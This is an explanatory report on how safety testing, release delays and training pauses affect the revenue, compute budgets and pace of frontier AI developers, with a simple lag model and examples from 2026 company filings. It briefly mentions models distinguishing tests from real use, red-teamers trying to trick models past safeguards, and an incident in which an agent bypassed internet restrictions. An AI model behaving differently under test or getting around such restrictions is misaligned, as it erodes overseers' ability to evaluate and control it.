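# How safety testing and deployment limits affect the pace and funding of AI development

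## How a frontier AI model is trained, tested, released and paid for

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and most sell access to their models. Before releasing a model, the developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for unwanted behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. Testing takes time, and the results sometimes lead a company to delay the release, offer the model only to selected customers, or keep it for its own use.

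People who follow the industry disagree about whether safety testing slows AI development as a whole. Some think it does, because testing delays releases, which loses the developer sales and leaves less money for the next, larger model. Others think development continues much as before, whatever the release date. To judge between these views, one has to know how a company makes a frontier model and where it gets the money.

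### From the start of training to replacement

The development cycle is the time from starting to train one model to releasing it and starting the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes the technical stages and notes that they often overlap in practice.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, images and other data, from which it acquires general knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The industry calls these chips, and time on them, compute. Late chip deliveries can delay pre-training, as can government restrictions on access to chips or data. The developer can also choose to delay it. Anthropic put off pre-training a new model in 2026 while it strengthened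 its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards successful attempts, such as code that runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between this later training and tests until the model meets their specifications, Bengio and colleagues write, so there is no clear point where training ends and testing begins. A developer can stop the whole run or withdraw only some of the tasks. NDTV reported that Anthropic withdrew its riskier ones.

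The company then tests the model internally before deployment. Staff check whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, try to trick it past its safeguards, and watch what it does when it works alone for long stretches. If the results are bad, the company may train the model further and test it again. Reliable testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Partly for this reason, companies learn from internal deployment, meaning their own use of a model, often before or without public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used limited internal access as a test stage, paused that access and later restored it.

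Many developers also let outside evaluators examine a model before release, including nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These evaluators generally cannot forbid a release, and they can delay one only if the developer has agreed to wait for their findings or the law requires it to wait. As of June 2026, President Trump had not yet issued an executive order that could require American developers to share new models with regulators before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

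Next, the developer often releases the model to a small group of customers it has chosen or vetted. Anthropic told investors that it uses "trusted access programs" to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The developer decides how long this stage lasts and may have reasons besides safety. Running a trained model for customers, called inference, also takes compute, and a company short of chips may be unable to serve everyone at once. Anthropic has said that demand for its models exceeds the compute it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a launch's small size alone whether caution or a shortage of compute explains it.

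At general release, anyone who pays can use the model through an app or in their own software. Missing safeguards, a regulator or a shortage of chips can delay this step, and the developer can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards if monitoring reveals a problem.

A model's commercial cycle ends when another model replaces it. Its sales window is the months in which the developer can charge a premium for it, before a rival or a successor matches it. Rivals can shorten that window without warning. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic told investors new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. A company that works this way will often have started on the successor while the current model is still in testing.

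### Four kinds of limit, and what triggers them

Press reports use "delay" and "pause" for several different events, which do not have the same costs.

When a developer delays a release, customers get the same model later. The developer loses the sales it would have made during the delay, and perhaps more if a rival launches first and shortens the period in which the model sells.

In a restricted release, the model may go on sale on time, but to fewer people or with some features blocked. The cost depends on how many customers the restriction shuts out and for how long. A company that blocks only advanced hacking requests may lose very little, whereas one that limits an entire model to fifty organisations gives up most of the market while the limit lasts.

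A model that is never released earns nothing directly, but its developer can still use it to write code, run experiments and teach other models. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Part of an unreleased model's value could reach paying customers through a student model that is released.

A pause in training does not affect products already on sale. It delays a future model, and the developer bears the financial cost later, when that model is released late or a rival releases one first. One safety concern can lead a company to impose more than one of these limits at once, so a count of "pauses" is of little use without knowing which activity each one stopped.

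Many of the limits come from a company's safety framework, a published set of rules that ties safeguards to what a model can do. The framework sets ability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the company tests whether its model is near one. If it is, the company must add protection, such as tighter security against theft of the model, filters on its answers or limits on who may use it. A framework can restrict training as well as release. Under the OpenAI rules quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model at the "High" level must have effective safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, of which nine gave conditions for halting deployment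 and eight for halting development. All twelve also provided for revising their rules. Most of this remains voluntary, though California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Where the money comes from

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies pay for it with money from sales, investors, debt and, for some, a rich parent company.

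A developer can spend sales revenue on training only after it has paid for inference, staff and marketing. Investors' money arrives in large lumps, often long before the company spends it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and held cash equal to 80% of that sum, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In November it closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A developer can also borrow by issuing ordinary bonds or convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Lenders charge more when they see more risk, and Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

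Having a parent company makes the most difference to how a lab is funded. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can pay for training out of its advertising profits, so a poor quarter for its AI products need not shrink the next training run. Funding categories also overlap, since some of the companies that supply Anthropic with compute are also investors in it, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

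The effect of lost sales on the next training run depends on the revenue share of funding, which is the fraction of the run's budget that comes from sales. Suppose a run costs $5 billion and sales pay for a fifth of it. If the developer loses a tenth of those sales, the budget falls by $100 million, or 2%. If sales pay for the entire run, losing a tenth of them cuts the budget by $500 million, or 10%. Both figures assume that no other funding replaces the lost sales, which may well not hold for a company with willing investors.

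Developers mostly buy compute in advance, because data centres take a long time to build and the companies that build them want firm orders first, partly because many of them borrow to do it. Anthropic has warned that contracted capacity could come late, or not at all, if its suppliers lose their own financing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Tom's Hardware reports that the company linked its recent revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Contracts can last for many years, such as Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, which runs until April 2036, according to Hindustan Times. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a developer has to reserve much of this capacity before it knows how much its customers will use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1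 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of use, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave at short notice.

If a release slips by a month, the developer doesn't lose the chips it ordered last year, and its next training run may well start on schedule. But its bills are still due, and if it sells less than it planned, it must find the money elsewhere or order less compute for later runs. Any damage from lost sales is therefore likely to appear a year or more after the delay that caused it, which makes the damage hard to observe or rule out.

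### Serial and parallel testing

Testing could delay the next model by affecting either the developer's funding or its schedule. As an example of the second, suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, could release it that day, and plans to begin pre-training the next model on the same day. If it tests the finished model for four weeks before releasing it, the release moves to 29 March.

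How long testing delays the next model depends on which staff and chips the tests use, and on whether the engineers need the findings before they start training. If separate staff run the tests on a small set of chips, testing and training run in parallel, and pre-training begins on 1 March as planned. If the testers need the training engineers or the main block of chips for the first two weeks, pre-training begins on 15 March. If the engineers need the complete findings to decide how to train the next model, perhaps because the tests may expose a fault in the training method, testing and training are serial, and the engineers wait all four weeks.

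A project's critical path is the sequence of steps that determines its finishing date. Testing is on the critical path of a release that has to wait for it. It is on the critical path of the next training run only if the two compete for the same staff or chips, or if the run needs the test findings. A report that safety checks "added a month" may therefore describe a delay to the launch alone.

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reported, and has acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express. But in a sample week in July 2026, the company gave only 6% of its research and development compute to safety, a category broader than testing. One week at one company is thin evidence, but if the figure is typical, a shortage of chips seems less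 likely to cause serial delay than a shortage of the right people or having to wait for findings that the next run needs.

### A chain of four links

The financial argument that safety testing slows AI development has four steps:

1. Testing adds time before release.
2. Time costs revenue.
3. Revenue funds compute.
4. Compute sets the date of the next model.

A lost month of sales delays the next model only if all four steps hold. Testing adds little time if the company does it alongside other work the release needs. A delay loses little revenue if customers wait and buy a month later. Revenue matters less to the compute budget when investors or a parent company will fund it. More compute brings the next model forward only if the developer lacks compute rather than research ideas or staff. The effect can also weaken at each step, so that a real delay to one release leads to only a very small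 delay to the next.

Serial testing and pauses in training both delay the next model directly, regardless of sales, so their effect doesn't depend on the two middle links.

The main views differ over which links hold. Those who think that lost sales slow the next model accept all four. Their opponents reply that development continues whether or not a model goes on sale, which denies the third link or the fourth. A separate dispute concerns competition. It may push companies to cut testing short, which would keep the first link weak, while customers who prefer a well-tested model may reward the wait, which would weaken the second. Others agree that testing and limits slow development and consider the slower pace worthwhile.

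## The view that lost sales slow the next model

On this view, a developer that releases a model late loses sales while customers wait. It then has less money for the next training run, which has to start later or use fewer chips. This slows AI development even if separate staff do the testing on separate chips, because the lost revenue still reduces what the developer can spend on the next model.

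The argument for this view is that a new model earns much of its money soon after release, and that the developer needs this money to build the next one.

### A few months at a premium

In June 2026, Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, argued that a new model has only a short period in which to earn money. He made the argument in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June. The US government had just used an export-control order to force Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, off the market. Ball wrote that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

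Ball pointed out that a developer spends an enormous sum on training before it earns anything from the model. It recovers a significant fraction of that sum in the few months after release, while the model is among the best available. Then competitors offer similar models and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which the developer has to recover its costs.

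The argument assumes that when a developer delays a release, its rivals still catch up on the same date. If a model is ready on 1 March and a rival will match it on 1 September, the developer has six months in which to charge a premium. If it waits until 1 April to release the model, it has only five months and permanently loses a sixth of its premium sales.

Prices in 2026 fit this account fairly well. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. But not all customers switch as soon as a cheaper model appears. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the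 text in August, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that American developers can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers. If investors came to believe the government would keep the best models off the general market, they would see the data centres as a mistake. Ball thought a market panic was plausible, though he noted that investors tend to play down this administration's abrupt policy changes.

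Ball was criticizing a government that restricted models without saying what would satisfy it. He didn't dispute the dangers, and he thought erring on the side of caution in a public release was probably prudent. But a developer loses the same sales whether officials or its own testers cause the wait, so his reasoning also applies to safety testing. The size of the effect depends on the fraction of training cost that a developer recovers early and on the number of months, and he gave no figure for either.

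### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed four months later and dated 26 October, has more detail. In it, the company describes its business to potential shareholders and includes a long section on the risks it faces.

Anthropic warned that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, NDTV reported. The company had recently delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month while it improved security. It also told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept such limits, according to Yeni Şafak.

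The company said in the confidential draft of its prospectus, which Reuters saw before the public filing, that new models drive revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them. The Indian Express reported that the company also named compute availability in the draft as the main limit on future demand for advanced AI.

Anthropic's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, and without adequate compute it may be unable to train ones that stay competitive, according to a revised November prospectus reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with the earlier warnings, this describes a cycle in which new models bring in revenue, revenue helps pay for compute, and the developer needs compute to train new models. A delay at any step would then delay the steps that follow, including the next round of models.

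This is good evidence that Anthropic considers the mechanism plausible, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warning that something "could" happen does a company little harm, while leaving the warning out could expose it to a lawsuit. Even before the filing appeared, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what the company could earn from its most capable models.

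More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. This is consistent with Ball's narrow window, but it may partly reflect how often developers release new models. When a new model comes out every few months, many customers switch to it, and the old model's revenue falls even though those customers would have kept paying for it. The figure therefore shows that spending follows new models quickly, but not how fast an old model would lose its customers if its successor were late.

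Anthropic's third quarter is a rough test of that. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and that the company returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. thezvi attributed much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Customers had disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again after the release of Opus 5.5.

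If thezvi is right, customers respond within months to a change in which company has the better model. A delay would put a developer in a similar position, selling an old model against a rival's new one. But he also mentions claims that usage dips in summer, and revenue still grew by 45% in three months, so any harm from falling behind was mild.

### Why a shortfall might reach the training budget

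Anthropic's revenue can fall faster than its costs. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and the company expects usage-based payments to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company has also committed to spending heavily on compute. Financial Express put its total commitments at $895.4 billion at the end of September, and Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay however its business performs, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate.

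According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that slower growth than planned could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk that it defaults on financing agreements. A developer in that position might order fewer chips for later and also use more of its existing chips to serve paying customers, which leaves fewer for training.

Investors could fill the gap, but their willingness to do so also depends on sales. Some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week after it disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. At a lower valuation, each new share raises less money. Disappointing sales may therefore reduce the budget by more than the lost revenue, because they also make the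 rest of the budget harder to raise. The disclosure may not fully explain the lower valuation, however, since investors were selling AI stocks around the world at the time.

The same shortfall would hurt some of the investors. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its compute and resell its models. Yeni Şafak reported that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than people expect, in which share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay their debts and companies never receive the revenue they promised one another. One late release would hardly cause this industry-wide problem, but the warning suggests that outside money might become scarce just when a developer needed it to replace lost sales.

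### The loop in numbers

How much a delay to one model sets back the next depends on a few quantities. The simple calculation below uses round numbers to illustrate how they combine. It is original to this report and is not a forecast, and neither Ball nor Anthropic has proposed it.

Suppose a model's sales are spread evenly over a window of W months, and testing delays its release by L months. The developer then loses the fraction L/W of the model's revenue. With a six-month window, a one-month delay loses a sixth.

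Let f be the fraction of the next training budget that comes from sales, and L/W the fraction of sales lost. If nothing replaces the lost sales, the budget falls by the fraction fL/W. For example, if sales pay for half the budget, losing a sixth of them cuts the budget by a twelfth.

To convert a funding shortfall into a delay, suppose that the compute a developer can afford for training grows g-fold each year. If the developer is short by a small fraction s, growth makes up the difference in about 12s/ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. With fivefold annual growth, a developer that is short by a tenth catches up in about three weeks.

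Putting these steps together, a lag of L months in one model sets back the next by about kL months, where

k = 12f / (W ln g).

So k is the number of months that each month of lag adds to the following model. If the developer also tests every model for d months before release, the lag of the nth model is

L(n) = d + kL(n−1).

Suppose testing delays each model by d, and lost sales delay it further by k times its predecessor's total delay. The first model is then late by d, the second by d + kd, the third by d + kd + k²d, and so on. The lag settles at d/(1−k) if k is less than 1, and keeps growing if k is 1 or more.

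Suppose a window of six months, fivefold growth in compute and one month of testing. A month is a realistic wait. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before broader release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), although compliance is voluntary.

| Revenue share f | k | Lag of first model | Second | Third | Eventual lag |
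|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.0 months | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 months |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 months |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.0 months | 2.1 | 3.4 | grows without limit |

When sales pay for a tenth of the budget, one month of testing produces a lag of 1.1 months, nearly all of it from the testing itself. When sales pay for half, the lag grows to 2.6 months. Above about 80%, k exceeds 1 and the developer falls further behind with every model.

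The lag grows over the first several models and then settles at 2.6 months. From then on, each model comes out 2.6 months later than it would have without testing, but the interval between releases returns to normal. Testing slows the developer permanently only above the threshold.

The threshold of 0.80 is too high, though, because the formula for the wait is accurate only for small shortfalls. The exact wait is −12 ln(1−s)/ln g months, which is longer than the simpler formula gives when the shortfall is large. At f = 0.1 the difference is negligible. At f = 0.5 the fifth model is 2.7 months behind instead of 2.4, and the lag then rises slowly past the level where it would settle under the simpler formula. With a month of testing, the real threshold is therefore close to 0.5. The lag can't grow forever under either formula, because a model that is six months late has missed its whole window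 and has no more premium sales to lose.

The length of the window matters as much as the revenue share. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note by investment analysts, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. If the window is 12 months and sales pay for half the budget, k is 0.31 and the lag settles at about 1.5 months. If the window is only four months, as Epoch AI's estimate for open models might suggest, k is 0.93 and the developer falls further behind until it misses the window.

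Slower growth in compute also strengthens the loop, because a developer that is short of money has to wait longer for growth to make up the same shortfall. If compute grows threefold a year instead of fivefold, k rises from 0.62 to 0.91 for a developer that gets half its budget from sales.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The calculation treats every sale in the missing month as lost. That is rarely true for a developer with customers, because most customers keep using its current model while they wait. The developer loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in. If the old model keeps two-thirds of the sales that the new one would have made, the loss and k are both a third as large. With half the budget from sales, k falls from 0.62 to 0.21 and the lag settles at about 1.3 months.

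PitchBook's analysts argue that Anthropic's advantage lies less in benchmark scores than in Claude Code, a programming tool that large companies have built deeply into the way they write and check software. Switching to another supplier remains expensive even after a benchmark lead fades. If so, a business customer will probably put up with an old model for a month. The Indian Express also reported that by September 2026 existing customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, after allowing for those who cut back or left.

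Payment by use, however, makes the loss larger. Someone who puts off buying a car for a month still buys the car, so the seller gets the money later. But a company that gives a month of programming work to a rival's model doesn't usually have Claude do the work again, so Anthropic loses those sales permanently. If the company has also moved its software to the rival, the cost of switching back now helps the rival keep the customer. A short delay probably costs much less than L/W of the revenue, while a delay long enough to make large customers switch could cost more. Finding out how much developers have actually lost requires records of individual delays.

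The calculation also assumes that testing never directly delays the next training run. If engineers have to wait a month for each model's test results before training the next, the fourth model will be four months late even if investors pay for everything. Anthropic's pause in pre-training was also a direct delay. Lost sales would add to such delays, and an observer who saw only that the models were late could easily blame the wrong cause.

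Developers order much of their compute a year or more ahead, so the revenue from one model may affect the budget of the model after next rather than the next one. In that case, the lag still settles at d/(1−k) but takes about twice as long to get there.

Another assumption is that a developer short of money waits until it can afford its planned training run. It could instead start on time with less compute and release a weaker model. In the formula this counts as the same setback, because reaching the planned level of ability still takes longer. It may look quite different to customers and rivals, since the release date doesn't change.

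The result depends most on the assumption that lost revenue isn't replaced from other sources. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. A company with that much in reserve can cover the loss of one month's premium sales without cutting spending on its next training run. Its effective f in the formula is close to zero until the reserve runs down or the company decides to preserve it. The loop fits a developer much better if it spends its revenue as it comes in and can't readily borrow.

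### When every developer waits

If the rivals also test for a month, the model that was ready on 1 March comes out on 1 April, and a rival matches it on 1 October instead of 1 September. The window is still six months long, so the developer collects the same revenue a month later.

The formula can cover this case with one more variable, h, the fraction of the lag that rivals match with delays of their own. The window then shrinks by (1−h)L months, and k falls to (1−h) times its earlier value. If sales pay for half the budget and rivals match half the delay, k drops from 0.62 to 0.31 and the lag settles at about 1.5 months. If all developers delay by the same amount, h is 1 and k falls to zero. Every model is then one month late because of its own testing, with no further delay from lost sales.

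So the view is much stronger about a developer that delays alone than about an industry that delays together, because a shared rule largely prevents the sales a lone developer would lose by being cautious. Anthropic's position fits this difference. As thezvi reads the filing, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow its gains in capability unless the rest of the industry does the same. Anthropic may have other reasons, including that one company's restraint does little for safety if its rivals carry on, but the financial reason would be enough.

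Even when every developer waits a month, the delay costs them money, because they have to pay for compute on time while revenue arrives late. That could matter a good deal to a company with little cash. The window also gets shorter unless the developer whose release would end it waits too. If the leading American companies all test for a month and a developer of open models doesn't, the window still closes on the old date for customers who are happy with the open model. The June executive order could produce either outcome. It asks all developers of the most capable models for early access but, as Cravath notes, expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer could decline and release first.

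Applying the same limit to every developer does much less to protect their sales when the limit is on who may buy a model. If the government allowed every developer to sell its best model to only a hundred companies, each model would still have its full six months at the frontier, but it would lose most of its customers. Those sales would not go to rivals or be made up later. Suppose such a rule removed half of each developer's sales, and sales paid for half of each budget. Every developer would have a quarter less to spend, and with fivefold growth in compute, each would need about two months to make up the difference. This is Ball's argument about the size of the market, which, unlike his argument about the narrow window, applies to an entire industry.

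## The view that development continues whether or not a model is released

Some people think AI development will continue at much the same pace even if a developer can't sell its newest model, because the developer still has the model, its staff and its chips. It can use the unreleased model to help build the next one, and it can run experiments on chips that would otherwise have served customers. Investors may also keep funding the developer, since they are paying for models they expect in the future. People who hold this view can accept that a delay reduces sales, but they doubt that the lost sales would have much effect on the next training run.

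### Investors and the next model

The argument about money predates the large revenues. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) urged people who feared extinction from AI to consider trying to slow it down, an idea she thought they had dismissed too quickly. peterhartree (2022) linked to her essay in *Katja Grace*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and readers discussed it in the comments.

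Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought Grace had grouped together quite different measures. He would define slowing AI as reducing how fast the best or average capabilities in the world improve, "regardless of whether or how they are deployed". By that definition, a company could hold back every release without slowing AI, as long as its models kept improving.

Seo Sanghyeon, another reader, objected that holding back deployment would reduce funding and so slow those improvements. Seo asked Brundage whether he thought that restraint wouldn't reduce funding, that less funding wouldn't slow progress, or that the argument failed for some other reason.

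Brundage replied on Christmas Day, mostly questioning how closely funding depended on releasing the best models. He said compute had become cheaper largely because of general progress in semiconductors, spending on video games and the use of less powerful AI systems. Investment in researchers, algorithms and compute was "only somewhat tied to deployment of the most powerful models". DeepMind, for example, had been useful to Google through fairly specialised products such as speech synthesis, and people described it as a long-term investment that didn't need immediate revenue. He added that companies could be much more restrained without stopping all deployment. But he said repeatedly that the link between deployment and funding might grow stronger.

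Anthropic used to need investors to pay for much of its compute, but its sales now cover nearly all its operating costs. In the first half of 2025, its revenue of $1.16 billion was half of its $2.33 billion compute bill, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. A year later, its revenue of $16.29 billion was almost twice its compute bill of $8.95 billion. After staff and other costs, it still made an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year, as Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* reported. Brundage's example of DeepMind remains more applicable, because Alphabet can still pay for DeepMind's research out of advertising.

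Investors do still look far ahead. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. First-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The valuation was therefore roughly 50 times annual sales at that rate, more than investors would pay for the models already on sale.

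Anthropic was also keeping one of its models, Claude Mythos, from the public at the time. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around the end of June 2026, says Anthropic had used the model internally since 24 February and still had not released it publicly. Investors evidently didn't insist on a general release before funding the company.

This is decent evidence that a developer can withhold one model and still raise money, but much weaker evidence about a developer with little else to sell. Anthropic had other models on the market, and its revenue more than doubled to $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Investors might react differently if several late releases left sales flat. Some valued the company lower in October after seeing more of its finances.

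Brundage's answer still works fairly well for a single delay at a company with ample cash or a rich parent company. Seo's objection is stronger for a long series of restricted releases, because investors base their expectations of future sales partly on current sales.

### Using a model without selling it

Engineers can use an unreleased model to write software, propose experiments, run them and analyse the results. As thezvi reads Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That plan depends more on Anthropic's researchers having access to the latest model than on customers having it.

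In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own work.

If the 26% figure is accurate, and people spend the time Claude saves them on the remaining 74% of the work, the team would finish the same work about 35% faster, rather than 26%, since 1 divided by 0.74 is 1.35. The gain is smaller if supervising Claude takes time or researchers often have to wait for chips, and larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

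OpenAI provided a more concrete example on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts show that a developer can produce a lot of research with a model it does not sell, but such a model might speed up AI research much less than mathematics. A mathematician mostly needs time to think, and a computer can check the answer with little computing power. Someone with a new idea for training AI has to test it by training a model, which takes scarce chips and sometimes weeks.

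Some people expect each model to speed up work on the next so much that development hardly depends on sales. Anthropic's percentage and OpenAI's manuscripts cannot show whether this is right, because neither measures how much sooner the next model arrives.

A simple calculation shows how much a developer's internal use of its models would have to raise research productivity to offset lost funding. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. Under that assumption, a developer with half as much research compute works at 71% of its former pace, so its models would have to make each unit of effort about 1.4 times as productive to make up the difference. If the pace rises in direct proportion to compute, they would have to double productivity. These figures are only rough, because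 Gan chose the square root as an illustration and also tests other values.

A developer can use its newest model internally whether or not it sells it, but selling it also brings in revenue. Internal use therefore explains why development continues when a release is held back, but it doesn't make up for the lost sales. A developer might improve its models faster than it did last year and still be slower than it would have been with the extra money. Someone who looked only at the faster progress would wrongly conclude that the delay hadn't slowed development.

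Internal use can keep research going only when a limit applies to customers alone, and a safety concern can stop internal use too. After an incident in September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A model that can't use tools can hardly run experiments. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the US export-control order against Claude Fable in June may also have delayed internal use, though it didn't delay development.

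### Chips that would have served customers

A developer that keeps a model off the market doesn't need chips to run it for customers. Anthropic's share prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan), which the company says it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. Because Anthropic orders most of this capacity in advance, the amount "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to Tom's Hardware. If customers use less than the company expected, it has spare chips.

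Gan calculates from the same accounts that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That share includes more than training new models. The table breaks it down, using the figures in Tom's Hardware.

| Use of compute, first half of 2026 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | at most $2.38 billion | 27% |
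| Free users | at most $0.64 billion (estimate) | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion (estimate) | 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

The 73% covers every row below the first. It includes free use of Claude, staff use of it for ordinary office work, and some safety research. It is also measured in dollars, which buy more computing on some chips than on others. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the last row, so the share that goes into building the next model could be well below 66%.

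By the same method, at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This share can change quickly. Gan cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A developer that uses more of its compute to serve customers has less left for research, but more it can redirect to research if a release is blocked.

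A high figure supports this view only in part. It means that most of the compute already goes to work other than serving customers, which a blocked release needn't interrupt. But it also means that moving the rest of the compute to that work would add little. If Anthropic had stopped serving all its paying customers and moved the chips they used to training, research and internal use, those activities would have had at most 40% more compute. On Gan's square-root assumption, research would have gone at most about 18% faster. A single delayed release frees far less compute, because most customers keep using the previous model, which also needs chips.

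Anthropic is already short of compute for its customers, so it could use the spare capacity to sell more of its older models instead of giving the chips to researchers. That would recover some of the lost revenue but would not directly help research. Gan thinks the company tends to favor research, because it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and appears to sell less than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. If he is right, researchers would probably get a good part of any chips that a delay freed.

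However, they may not be the right chips. The filing warns that if the company's needs change, it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them, which is in some tension with the phrase "fungible pool". Anthropic uses four families of chips from different suppliers, and a system set up to answer millions of short requests may not work well for training a large model.

The larger difficulty is the revenue those chips bring in from serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. A company that moves a dollar's worth of chips to research therefore gives up several dollars that it could have spent on compute. The least profitable customers bring in less than this average, but the gap between revenue and serving costs is wide.

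The developer can't turn all that money into new chips straight away, though, and Anthropic pays more for compute it needs at short notice. Withholding a model may therefore give researchers more chips this quarter but fewer next year. The argument from chips is sound for a short delay but weakens as the delay goes on, unless the developer has so much cash that the lost sales wouldn't have changed its chip orders.

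### The gap between internal and public models

If development continues, a limit on release mainly changes who can use the best AI. The developer moves on to stronger models while everyone else is still using an old one. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety advocates have paid too little attention to this gap, and tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

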